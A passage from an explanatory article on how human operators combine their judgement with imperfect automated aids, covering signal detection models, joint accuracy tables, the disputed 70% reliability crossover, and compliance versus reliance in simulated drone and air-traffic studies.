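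High accuracy may not require such uniform work. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) describes a model that can also respond to disruptions and work out moves it was not trained on. Folding boxes and fixing vacuums are fiddlier jobs than moving tablets, so this counts against the idea that robots are accurate only when every movement is the same. Both are still defined jobs with a clear end. A robot that is right 99% of the time would also still fail about three times a day at the pace of the Shanghai shop.

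Relatively few humanoid robots do factory work. Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint cited by Gasgoo. About 13% went into manufacturing and 5% into logistics. Over 60% went to entertainment, commercial performances, education and data collection, and about 19% to guiding visitors and greeting shoppers.

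## The best that an operator and an inaccurate machine can do together

An inaccurate robot can still be useful to someone who has evidence of their own. For example, a rescuer looking through a drone's pictures judges whether a pale shape under a tree is a person, and the drone's alert, or the lack of one, is a second piece of evidence. Signal detection theory gives the best possible result from combining the two. Real operators usually do worse, and no amount of training or good design can take them past that limit.

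### How far an alert should move the operator

An operator working alone should set β, the strength of evidence needed for a yes, by the same rule as the drone. With an aid, the operator should accept weaker evidence after an alert and demand stronger evidence after silence. Meyer and Kuchar give the exact adjustments, in which both rates are the aid's:

β after an alert = β alone × false-alarm rate / hit rate

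β after silence = β alone × (1 − false-alarm rate) / (1 − hit rate)

An operator using the 80% accurate search drone should divide β by four after an alert and multiply it by four when there is no alert. Suppose the operator would normally send a team only if a shape looked at least twice as likely to come from a person as from a rock. After an alert, the operator should send the team even if the shape looks twice as likely to come from a rock as from a person. Without an alert, the operator should send the team only if the shape looks at least eight times as likely to come from a person.

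The second criterion is 16 times the first, and that ratio depends only on the aid. The base rate and the costs raise or lower both criteria by the same factor. The operator's skill doesn't affect the ratio either, but a skilled operator meets fewer borderline cases, so the shift changes their answer less often.

An operator may need to adjust by different amounts for an aid's alert and for its silence. In Meyer and Kuchar's worked example, operator and aid both have a d′ of 1, a false alarm is half as bad as a miss, and the aid alerts readily. On a scale where empty places average −0.5 and targets average 0.5, the operator's best cutoff is −0.69 without the aid, −1.32 after an alert and 0.31 after silence. Silence moves the cutoff by 1.0 and an alert by only 0.6, because an aid that alerts readily gives more information when it is silent.

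### How much the pair gains

Meyer and Kuchar computed the best joint sensitivity for many combinations of operator and aid, then fitted a formula to the results:

joint d′ = √(d′H² + d′A² − 0.3 · d′H · d′A)

Here d′H is the operator's sensitivity and d′A is the aid's. The formula accounts for 99.7% of the variation in the computed values, though it isn't derived from theory.

The table shows what an operator could achieve with machines of different accuracy. The operator is right 80% of the time when targets and non-targets are equally common, which means a d′H of 1.68. The fourth column gives the best result for an aid with its threshold midway, calculated directly instead of with the formula.

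| Machine alone | d′A | Pair, by the formula | Pair, worked out directly | Pair, if the machine shows its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 80.0% | 80.7% | 81.0% |
| 70% | 1.05 | 82.2% | 82.7% | 83.9% |
| 80% | 1.68 | 86.4% | 86.3% | 88.3% |
| 90% | 2.56 | 92.3% | 91.8% | 93.7% |
| 95% | 3.29 | 95.8% | 95.5% | 96.8% |

A machine that is 60% accurate adds almost nothing, even for an operator who uses it perfectly. A 70% machine adds two or three percentage points. The pair improves most on its better member when the operator and machine are equally accurate, but even then by only about six points. With a 95% machine the pair is very accurate, but nearly all of that accuracy comes from the machine.

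The last column is based on an older result that Meyer and Kuchar cite. If the machine shows the operator its full score instead of a yes or no, the 0.3 term disappears and joint d′ rises to √(d′H² + d′A²). A yes-or-no alert loses information because it looks the same whether the software barely passed its threshold or found an unmistakable human outline. For two equally good detectors, showing the score adds about two more points.

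The formula could mislead a designer when the aid's d′ is less than 0.3 times the operator's, because it then wrongly predicts that the pair will do worse than the operator alone. An ideal operator could never do worse with an aid, since they could ignore it. The 60% machine is almost exactly at this threshold, but the threshold comes from the curve fitting and doesn't mark an accuracy at which aids become harmful.

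*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019) compared certified airport screeners, who averaged a d′ of 2.31, with novices, who averaged 1.32. An aid improved the novices' detection but made no measurable difference to the screeners'. This fits the model's prediction that strong operators gain little, though the difference between the two groups' gains fell just short of statistical significance.

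Over 1,000 cases, the 95% machine makes 50 errors, and the ideal operator overrules it about 14 times, correctly in nine and wrongly in five. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) proposes measuring the operator's contribution as the share of the uncertainty about the operator's action that remains once the machine's output is known. The measure is 1 if the operator acts independently of the machine and 0 if the machine's output fully determines the operator's action. For the table's operator, acting ideally, the measure is about 0.95 with the 60% machine, 0.58 with the 80% machine and 0.10 with the 95% machine. Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a human in the loop doesn't guarantee a meaningful human contribution. In this case, the human could contribute more only by making the results worse.

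The operator has to weigh the two pieces of evidence to get these gains. A simple rule won't do it. Suppose an operator and a machine, both 80% accurate, report a target only if both of them see one. They catch 64% of targets and correctly dismiss 96% of empty places, which averages 80% when the two are equally common, so the second detector has added nothing. Reporting a target if either sees one gives the same 80%, with the errors reversed. The strict rule does much better when targets are rare and the loose one when they are common, as Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) note in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*

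### What the ideal takes for granted

Meyer and Kuchar list six assumptions, and search and rescue would strain most of them:

- Operator and organisation share the same payoffs. A rescuer whose boss complains about wasted call-outs, but never hears about the people nobody found, doesn't.
- The cost of an error doesn't depend on whether the aid alerted. In practice, missing a person after ignoring an alert probably looks worse at the inquiry than missing one the drone also missed.
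- The evidence follows bell curves of equal width, and an alert doesn't change how well the operator sees. Meyer and Kuchar themselves mention an experiment that suggests otherwise, perhaps because people look harder after an alert.
- Events are independent over time, although consecutive drone pictures often show the same bush.
- Operator and aid make independent errors, once one knows whether a target is there.
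- Every decision is a yes or a no.

If an alert made the operator look harder, the operator and machine together would perform better than the figures in the table. Most other violations of the table's assumptions make them perform worse, and shared errors probably reduce their performance the most.

The model also does not account for the demands on the operator's attention. In the model, the operator examines every place, including those where the machine gives no alert. An operator who looks only at the alerts cannot find more targets than the machine does.

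### Too much weight and too little

An operator who misjudges the machine will shift the criterion by the wrong amount. The next table keeps the same 80% operator and gives the pair's accuracy when the operator treats the machine as better or worse than it is:

| Machine's real accuracy | Ignored | Treated as 60% | Treated as 80% | Treated as 95% | Always obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80.0% | 80.7% | 77.4% | 67.0% | 60.0% |
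| 80% | 80.0% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| 95% | 80.0% | 85.4% | 93.0% | 95.5% | 95.0% |

An operator loses 0.7 points by ignoring the 60% machine, but does 13 points worse than working alone by treating it as a 95% machine. An operator who doesn't know whether a weak aid deserves any weight should therefore give it very little.

The opposite is true of the 95% machine. An operator loses half a point by always obeying it and more than 15 by ignoring it. Treating it as an 80% machine, which most people would call healthy scepticism, loses 2.5 points and leaves the pair worse than the machine alone.

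When the operator and the machine are both 80% accurate, trusting the machine too much or too little does no serious harm. The pair's accuracy falls back towards 80%, but never below it. Meyer and Kuchar therefore advise designers to take most care over the operator's trust when the two sensitivities are far apart, where only a narrow range of trust makes the pair better than its better member. An 80% accurate operator must treat a 95% accurate machine as at least about 90% accurate to do better than the machine alone, and must treat a 60% accurate machine as less than 70% accurate to gain from using it. People tend to make the more harmful mistake in both cases, giving weak aids too much weight and strong ones too little.

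Campagner and colleagues give a test for this that doesn't assume bell curves. Suppose the machine is more accurate than the operator, and the operator never rejects an answer on which both agree. The pair is then more accurate than either alone if and only if the operator is right more than half the time when overruling the machine. If the operator is more accurate, the condition is instead that the machine is right more than half the time when the operator gives way to it.

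They applied their conditions to seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw a machine's, and then gave a final answer. The pair did better than either alone in only three. In a study of knee scans, radiologists kept their own answer 440 times when the machine disagreed, and they were wrong 238 of those times. The pair's accuracy was 77%, slightly better than the radiologists alone (76%) but worse than the machine (80%). Reading scans is different from operating drones, and some of the machines were simulated, but any robot operator could use a log to count how often overruling the machine turns out to be right.

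### When both make the same errors

An operator who checks the software's result by looking at the same dark photograph will often miss the same person the software missed. Meyer and Kuchar warn that operator and aid often have correlated information, so their own estimates of the gain from combining the two are probably too high.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, work out how much correlation matters. They studied image labelling with several possible labels, but the central expression carries over to yes-or-no detection. If both detectors report full scores and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

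joint d′ = √[(d′H² + d′A² − 2ρ · d′H · d′A) / (1 − ρ²)]

With no correlation, this reduces to the formula behind the last column of the first table. If an operator and a machine are each right 80% of the time, the pair reaches 88.3% when their errors are independent, 84.3% when the correlation is 0.4 and 81.9% when it is 0.7. A less accurate machine loses its value at a lower correlation. A machine that is right 70% of the time raises the same operator's accuracy to 83.9% when their errors are independent, but only to 80.7% when the correlation is 0.4.

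A machine adds nothing when ρ equals the ratio of the weaker d′ to the stronger. For the 60% machine that ratio is 0.3, so even a mild correlation with the operator's errors makes it worthless. At higher correlations, the formula predicts that joint accuracy rises again, because a poor detector can become a gauge of the shared error. If fog misleads the software badly and the operator slightly, the software's reading indicates how thick the fog is, and the operator can correct for it by leaning away from what the software reports. This correction requires knowing the correlation precisely, so rescuers on a hillside will not make it.

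Measured correlations vary widely. Steyvers and colleagues had people and image-recognition networks label 4,800 pictures blurred with varying amounts of noise. The correlation between a person and a network was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. On that evidence, a machine is a better partner for a person than a second person of the same accuracy.

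Shared errors don't always eliminate the gain. In one of the studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of growths in the bowel. The endoscopists were right 77% of the time and the machine 73%. Both were wrong together in 13% of the judgements, about twice the 6% expected if their errors were independent. Together they still reached 80%. If the endoscopists had accepted every shared answer and chosen correctly whenever they and the machine disagreed, they would have reached 87%, so they achieved less than a third of the possible improvement.

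All of this assumes that the operator knows how good the machine is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what an operator can safely do without that knowledge. Their setting is estimating a quantity, such as the result of an experiment, instead of saying yes or no, but they show that the main result also holds for decisions about whether to invest in a project. If the machine's quality is known, any information it has that the operator lacks will help. If the operator knows only that the machine is better than some minimum, a small and cautious weight on its output is still certain to help, provided the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions. If the errors go in the same direction, a guaranteed gain exists only when:

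γ < δ × v

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that the operator considers possible, δ is the smallest covariance between the machine's estimate and the truth, and v is the share of the variation in the operator's estimates that is due to error. A good operator has a small v, so even a little shared error removes the guarantee. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.8, the cautious rule beat the operator alone only when the operator's estimates were noisier than the machine's.

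Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96 on a set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of social-science experiments. Asking the model to argue against the obvious answer reduced these to 0.50 and −0.34. The second was the only case, among 12 combinations of prompt and task, in which an instruction turned the correlation negative. A language model given the same news as the forecasters may share more of their errors than a thermal camera shares with a rescuer's eyes. For a robot, the easiest way to make errors less alike is probably to give the machine and the operator different sensors, or at least different images.

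### Four ways to share a search for targets

In the ideal pair, the operator studies everything, which a farm or a rescue service has to pay for. In *An Objective Function to Evaluate Performance of Human–Robot Collaboration in Target Recognition*, Bechar, Meyer and Edan (2009) add the costs of time and work to signal detection theory. The research grew out of work on fruit-picking robots, which then missed too much fruit and raised many false alarms. In *Human-robot collaboration for improved target recognition of agricultural robots*, an early experiment on pictures taken in the field, Bechar and Edan (2003) found that collaboration between operator and robot increased detection and reduced the time it took.

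The model compares four levels of collaboration:

| Level | Robot | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Takes no part in detection | Finds and marks every target |
| Robot recommends | Suggests targets | Confirms the correct suggestions and marks targets the robot missed |
| Operator corrects | Marks targets | Cancels the wrong marks and adds targets the robot missed |
| Autonomous | Marks targets | Takes no part in detection |

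The two middle levels use the same detections, but at one a detection counts only if the operator confirms it, and at the other it counts unless the operator cancels it. Which level takes less work depends on what share of the detections are right. The search drone with 40 hits and 190 false alarms would need 40 confirmations or 190 cancellations, so it should only recommend targets for the operator to confirm. In a melon field where half of 1,000 objects are melons, the same software would produce 400 hits and 100 false alarms, so the robot should mark the targets and the operator should cancel the false alarms. At either level, the operator would also have to mark the targets that the robot missed.

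An objective function is a formula that scores each option so that one can choose the best. Bechar and colleagues' version adds up six terms:

value = gains from hits + gains from correct rejections − cost of misses − cost of false alarms − cost of time − cost of operations

Each of the first four terms multiplies the number of times an outcome occurs by the value of that outcome. The time term accounts for how long the whole system takes, including the operator's decisions. The operations term is a penalty for every object the system marks, rightly or wrongly, because a robot arm uses as much effort reaching for a leaf as for a melon. Bechar and colleagues calculated the best human and robot settings for each level, then compared the levels using those settings.

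The autonomous level was best when the robot was more sensitive than the human. An ideal pair is always at least as accurate as the robot alone, so the reason is presumably the operator's cost. To illustrate with invented prices, suppose every error costs one euro and the operator is the 80% operator from the earlier tables. Over 1,000 objects, adding this operator to a 70% machine prevents 127 errors, so each look is worth up to 12.7 cents. With an 80% machine a look is worth 6.3 cents, and with a 95% machine less than half a cent. An operator who earns 18 euros an hour and takes three seconds per object costs 1.5 cents a look, which is worth paying with the first two machines but not the third. If each look takes 15 seconds, it costs 7.5 cents and is worth paying for only with the 70% machine.

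Oren, Bechar and Edan (2012), in *Performance analysis of a human-robot collaborative target recognition system*, analyzed the same function more fully and confirmed that the operator's decision time strongly influences performance. They also found that tasks fall into two types, those where it is best to focus on avoiding false alarms and those where it is best to focus on finding every target. A slow, careful operator may therefore be a poor match for a fast robot whose errors matter little, but a good one for a robot looking for missing people, where a miss is so serious that almost any amount of looking is justified.

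The best collaboration level changes as light fades, operators tire or the robot moves into denser leaves, because each change alters the values in the function. Tkach, Bechar and Edan (2011) developed algorithms that switch levels in real time, described in *Switching Between Collaboration Levels in a Human–Robot Target Recognition System*. These algorithms need continuous estimates of how well the human and robot are performing, which are hard to get in a search where nobody finds out which targets were missed.

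In the cases Bechar and colleagues tested, the manual level was never the best. Bechar, Edan and Meyer (2006) used an earlier version of the model in *Optimal collaboration in human-robot target recognition systems* and wrote that collaboration will "always" improve on the best a single human can do. By 2009 they wrote "in general". The result follows almost directly from their method, which assumes that the operator gives every detection exactly the weight it deserves. Extra information can't make such an operator worse, as long as it takes little time or effort to look at. Because the model compares each level at its best, it can't show what happens when an operator trusts a robot that is right 60% of the time as if it were right 95% of the time.

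## Whether there is an accuracy below which a machine does harm

Operators sometimes do worse with an aid than without one, although an ideal operator could always ignore a useless aid. Human-factors researchers have tried to find the crossover point, which is the reliability at which an aid stops lowering joint performance and starts raising it. The usual figure is about 70%.

The argument for a crossover runs as follows:

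1. Operator and aid do better together as the aid becomes more reliable.
2. Operators keep depending on an aid even when it is so poor that they would do better to ignore it.
3. A bad enough aid therefore drags the pair below what the operator achieves alone, a good enough aid lifts the pair above it, and at some reliability in between the aid makes no difference.

If the premises hold, each operator has a crossover for each job. A design rule such as "never field an aid below 70%" also requires the crossover to be roughly the same across operators and jobs.

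### Where the 70% comes from

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They counted 20 studies behind these comparisons, while Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), who describe the method in detail in *Separation Management*, count 16. A study qualified if its operators knew that the aid made mistakes and could see the raw information the aid used, if some of them worked unaided, and if it reported enough to calculate the aid's reliability.

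Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison +1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if it did neither. They gave a few comparisons between several aids +2 or −2. The best-fitting straight line through these scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

Scores based on statistical significance depend on how many people took part. A big study can turn a trivial difference into a 1, and a small study can turn a serious one into a 0. Rein and colleagues, who were working for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), used effect sizes instead, meaning the gap between aided and unaided performance divided by the standard deviation. They also dropped studies that had no usable comparison with unaided work and added three others, which left 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their best line was:

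effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The estimated benefit crosses zero at 65% accuracy, close to the earlier figure, but the 95% interval runs from 39% to 72%. The lower end of that interval excludes very little, because an aid that answered a balanced yes-or-no question correctly 39% of the time would be worse than a coin toss.

The individual results show why the estimate is so loose. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. These are some of the comparisons:

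| Task | Aid's reliability | Effect of the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Flying a simulated aircraft, with other jobs to do | 60% | −2.37 to +0.37 |
| Operating unmanned aircraft, with other jobs to do | 64% | −0.78 to −0.42 |
| Operating unmanned aircraft, with other jobs to do | 80% | −0.33 to −0.02 |
| Air traffic control, by certified controllers | 67% | +0.07 |
| Air traffic control, by certified controllers | 75% | +0.49 |
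| Artificial visual search, with no other job | 67% | +2.89 to +3.23 |
| Baggage screening by volunteers, with no other job | 78% | +0.61 to +2.46 |

Aids with a reliability between 60% and 67% had effects ranging from severe harm to very large benefit. All nine negative results in the analysis came from two flight simulation studies by Wickens and Dixon's own research group, which used very similar tasks. The reliability at which the line crosses zero therefore depends largely on that group's work. Rein and colleagues point out that without those two studies no crossover could be calculated, because none of the other ten found any harm.

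The analysis supports the premise that joint performance rises with reliability, but only weakly, since reliability accounted for 24% of the variation in effect size. The aid's hit rate and positive predictive value had no dependable relation to the benefit. More false alarms seemed to go with less benefit, but the trend reversed when Rein and colleagues removed four extreme comparisons.

More reliable aids may also change what operators do without clearly making them more accurate. In *The effects of the reliability of an automatic target recognition system*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2015) tested 12 expert analysts of radar images. When the software that marked targets was more reliable, the analysts found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. The same pattern would appear if the analysts had only become more willing to call something a target.

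### A warning system that scores 96% or 19%

The FAA wanted a threshold because it was deciding whether to put warnings from its Conflict Probe on controllers' main radar display. The software predicts, up to 20 minutes ahead, that two aircraft will come too close to each other. Controllers saw its warnings on a secondary screen and generally believed that it raised too many false alarms.

FAA engineers had tested the probe on recorded traffic from the Washington area, shifting the aircraft in time to create conflicts. They defined a conflict as two aircraft coming within 5 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. They counted every pair that came within 25 miles and 4,000 feet as an encounter, which gave them about 17,000 encounters. The best version of the probe classified 96.4% of them correctly, far above any accuracy proposed as the point below which a machine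 does harm.

Most of that score came from correctly giving no alert for aircraft that no controller would have worried about, such as a pair 24 miles apart. Rein and colleagues therefore recalculated reliability without counting any correct non-alerts, dividing hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. The best score fell to 19.2%, far below any proposed crossover. Traffic from the Chicago area scored 94.8% by the first method and 24.4% by the second.

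If the two Washington scores had come from the same version of the software, the probe would have made about 9 correct warnings, 36 errors and 955 correct silences in 1,000 encounters. Counting only 58 of those silences would put its reliability at 65%. Whether the probe passes therefore depends on how close two aircraft must be to count as an encounter.

The 65% crossover has the same defect, because some of the 12 studies behind it reported no correct silences, while in others correct silences made up as much as 95% of all events. Rein and colleagues concluded that a silence should raise an accuracy score only to the extent that it gives the controller useful information, and that controllers would have to help decide which silences do.

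The FAA then tried to find the threshold directly. In *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016) had eight controllers, who averaged 26 years' experience, each manage simulated traffic in 12 sessions. They planned to vary the probe's reliability in steps, but errors in the set-up kept the main settings fixed at values that made the probe less reliable than the one in service.

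The controllers ignored the probe when its warnings appeared only on the secondary screen, so those sessions unintentionally came close to a test without an aid. When the warnings also appeared on the main display, the controllers took less than half as long on average to correct a poor altitude instruction, though observers noted a slight tendency to react to the probe instead of looking ahead for conflicts. Eight controllers are too few to establish the accuracy below which an aid does harm, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a warning system with many false alarms must make skilled operators perform worse.

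### Experiments with aids that are right half the time

In *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) put the threshold lower, at about 55%. They asked 36 students to decide whether a vehicle in a grey aerial-style picture was a passenger vehicle, such as a taxi or bus, or another kind, such as a military vehicle. The students worked first without an aid and then with aids that were right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, in varying order. They knew each aid's reliability in advance.

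| Aid | Correct answers | Completion time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 32.8 s | 33.9 |
| 50% | 95.7% | 33.0 s | 35.3 |
| 70% | 95.4% | 31.3 s | 31.2 |
| 90% | 96.6% | 27.1 s | 25.2 |

The students' accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, so the study found no crossover for accuracy. The 55% comes from straight lines through the other two columns, which cross the unaided level at 54.4% for time and 56.9% for workload. The harm below that level is slight. The 50% aid slowed the students by an average of a fifth of a second, a difference that was not significant.

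Two features of the design make the threshold hard to compare with the earlier ones. The students always worked unaided first, so practice may have made them faster by the time they had an aid, which would lower the apparent crossover. The aid also labelled every picture as a passenger vehicle, so its "reliability" was its positive predictive value, and the label did not help the students tell one picture from the next. With the 90% aid, nine in ten pictures did show passenger vehicles, so the students may have responded faster because they were usually pressing the same key.

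In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a more conventional aid. Students judged whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse, while a cartoon figure above it suggested an answer. One figure was right 82% of the time and another 50%, which is no better than guessing between two equally likely answers. Some shapes were easy to classify and others were difficult.

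In the first experiment, each student judged 400 shapes with one aid before switching to the next, and learned after every shape whether the answer was correct. Students were slower with the 50% aid than without an aid, but not significantly less accurate. The second experiment, with 36 new students, randomly mixed shapes shown with either aid and shapes shown without one. This time the 82% aid raised accuracy on difficult shapes but made no significant difference on easy ones. Both aids slowed students down. Students were slightly less accurate with the 50% aid than without an aid, though the difference could have been due to chance.

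These students mostly did not rely on an aid they should have ignored, and neither did the students judging vehicles. If they had accepted everything from the 90% aid, they would have scored about 90% instead of 96.6%. But Zhang and colleagues may understate the problem, because they excluded four of the first 36 students for being right less than half the time on difficult shapes when the 82% aid was wrong. The researchers took this as a sign that the four were not engaged in the task, but people who follow an aid too readily get the same scores.

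Other people have kept following useless aids. Meyer and Kuchar cite experiments from 2001 in which participants ran a simulated production process with a red or green warning light. In some conditions the light was unrelated to the state of the process, but participants kept responding to it. Operators can evidently learn to disregard a bad aid. Their chances seem best when they do one simple job and find out immediately whether each answer was right, but searchers on a mountain may never find out what they missed.

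### What moves the crossover

The signal-detection model behind the ideal pair also shows where the crossover falls for an operator who misjudges the aid. Suppose that targets and non-targets are equally common, that an aid's hits and correct silences are equally frequent, and that operator and aid make independent errors. The operator gives every aid the same weight, as if it had the accuracy in the first column. The other columns give the real accuracy the aid needs before it stops doing harm:

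| Operator treats the aid as | Operator alone is right 70% of the time | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% accurate | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 80% accurate | 65% | 66% | 66% |
| 90% accurate | 68% | 72% | 74% |
| 95% accurate | 70% | 76% | 80% |
| Always right | 70% | 80% | 95% |

The crossover accuracy, below which the aid does harm, ranges from 55% to 95% and depends most on how much weight the operator gives the aid. In every row, it is lower than the accuracy the operator assumes. The harm therefore comes from giving the aid too much weight, and the same aid that is 70% accurate can help one operator and harm another.

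The published figures of 65% and 70% are close to what the model gives for people who treat every aid as 80% to 90% accurate. This may be a coincidence, because many of the studies did not examine how much their operators trusted the aid.

Greater skill raises the accuracy below which an aid does harm, but only for operators who defer heavily to the aid. Rein and colleagues warned that experienced controllers, who already do well, might perform worse even with an aid that is right 80% or 90% of the time. In the model, this happens only if they nearly always obey the aid. The available evidence doesn't support the warning either. Certified controllers did better with an aid that was right 75% of the time, and the airport screeners in the 2019 baggage study showed no measurable change with theirs.

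*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) argues that people who cannot tell when they or the aid are likely to be wrong should always accept its advice if it is more accurate than they are, and always ignore it if it is less accurate. That puts the crossover at the operator's own accuracy, as in the last row of the table. The model's other operators can do better because they know how clear each picture looked to them, and so have some idea of when they are likely to be wrong.

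Task difficulty mostly affects how much an aid can help. Students had little room to improve on Zhang and colleagues' easy shapes, so even a good aid could do little except distract them. A harder task also lowers operators' own accuracy, so an aid can be less accurate before it harms the performance of those who tend to obey it.

A heavy workload can make an inaccurate aid more helpful or more harmful. Overloaded operators do worse alone, so a mediocre aid can more easily improve their performance, but they also have less time to check the aid and may follow it more. All nine negative results in the FAA analysis came from people doing several jobs at once, and the measured job was not their main one. This suggests that under a heavy workload the harm from depending on the aid outweighs the benefit, although the evidence comes from only two studies. Search-drone operators, who may be flying,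 navigating and talking on the radio, are more like those participants than like students looking at one shape at a time.

When targets are rare, reliability can be useless for finding the point below which a machine does harm. A search drone could pass a 70% reliability test by raising few alerts or none.

*Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, a thesis on soldiers using an automated aid to look for vehicles, found that the reliability the aid needed depended on the target's distance, the kind of error the aid made, and whether the soldiers had to spot a vehicle or identify its type. It reports "very little consistency between thresholds". These factors affected the soldiers' trust and sense of workload less than their performance, so soldiers may not notice when an aid starts to make them perform worse.

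The model leaves out the time and attention it takes to look at the aid. Zhang and colleagues' 50% aid took up students' time even though they gave it little weight, and the FAA's controllers found the extra warnings from the older version of the probe a nuisance. An aid can therefore do some harm even when operators judge it perfectly, if the job is urgent enough for lost seconds to matter.

### How far 70% can serve as a design rule

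A pass mark of 70% is not defensible. The estimate depends on two studies from one group, its interval in the more careful analysis extends down to 39%, and an engineer can move a real system above or below 70% by redefining what counts as an event.

The 70% figure has some use as a warning. If targets and non-targets are about equally common, and the operator has other work to do and seldom learns which alerts were wrong, an aid less than about 70% accurate should be shown to help before anyone relies on it. Below 60%, the time spent looking at the aid could easily cancel its benefit, which is tiny at best. An aid above 70% still needs testing, especially if its operators are good at the job and tend to follow its recommendations.

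The direct test of whether an aid does harm is to have the same operators do the job with and without it, in balanced order, and to measure errors and time on all their tasks. For a search drone, the test pictures should contain people about as rarely as real hillsides do. This comparison would show a rescue team whether the aid helps its own searchers, without the team having to decide how many empty patches of hillside count as cases where the drone was right not to raise an alert.

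## False alarms, misses and the two kinds of reliance

Two aids can both be right 60% of the time and still need to be used in opposite ways. One may raise many false alarms but never miss a real problem, so its operator should check every alert but can safely do other work while it is silent. The other may miss most real problems but never raise a false alarm, so its operator should act on every alert at once and keep looking for problems while it is silent.

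In papers from 2001 and 2004, the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished operators' compliance with alerts from their reliance on silence. According to Meyer, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance on silence. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, note that Meyer implied that each kind of error affects only one response, and add that this could be the best way for an operator to respond.

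That is strictly true only if the aid makes just one kind of error. If an aid never misses, its silence is conclusive, however many false alarms it raises. Most aids make both errors, so false alarms should lower an operator's trust in both their alerts and their silence. If the search drone's false-alarm rate doubled to 40% and its hit rate stayed the same, an alert would multiply the odds of a target by two instead of four, and silence would divide them by three instead of four.

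### Simulated drone flights

In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006), Dixon and Wickens described two experiments in which participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched gauges for system failures. An aid sounded an alert when it detected a failure. The aid's false alarms were associated with worse detection of failures, and its misses with worse performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance with alerts and reliance on silence were relatively independent. In their later paper with McCarley, they wrote that false alarms had appeared to affect both, but the experiments were not sensitive enough to confirm it.

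Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) repeated part of this work with an eye tracker in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. They divided 39 student pilots into four groups. The pilots flew to assigned targets, looked for small camouflaged targets on the way and monitored the gauges, which showed ten failures over the session. One unreliable aid made three false alarms and one miss, and the other made three misses and one false alarm. The researchers called both 60% reliable because they compared the four errors with the ten failures and didn't count the times an aid was correctly silent.

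| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at gauges, low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Camouflaged targets found, low workload | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Delay before first look at gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond to a failure, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

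Most of this fits Meyer's account. Pilots whose aid mostly missed failures spent more time looking at the gauges and seemed to find fewer camouflaged targets, though that difference was only marginally significant. When their aid raised an alert, they looked at the gauges within about four seconds. Pilots whose aid mostly raised false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, then about seven more to check them before responding.

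One result does not fit. The aid whose errors were mostly false alarms announced nearly every failure, so its pilots had little reason to watch the gauges when it was silent. They still looked at the gauges about twice as much as pilots with the perfect aid, and about as much as pilots with no aid.

The effect of both unreliable aids depended on the pilots' workload. When workload was low, every group detected all the failures, and pilots with any of the aids responded faster than those without one. When workload was high, pilots with either unreliable aid detected far fewer failures than pilots without an aid. A test run only at low workload would therefore have suggested that both aids were useful. The exact percentages are uncertain because each pilot faced only ten failures.

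### Whether false alarms do more damage than misses

Three false alarms per pilot are too few to show much about independence, so Dixon and colleagues designed an experiment with 32 errors per student. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a drifting target while they monitored a gauge. They needed mental arithmetic to tell whether the gauge was within its safe range. Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge showed a failure in half of them. The researchers told students with an unreliable aid which kind of error to expect, and after each trial the screen showed them whether they had answered correctly.

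| | No aid | Perfect aid | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid's hits | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| Aid's false alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Aid's misses | – | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Aid's correct silences | – | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| Students' sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Time to respond to a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Time to respond after a correct alert | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

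Misses affected only how much students relied on the aid's silence. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alerts as fast as students with the perfect aid did, but they tracked the target less accurately, presumably because they were watching the gauge.

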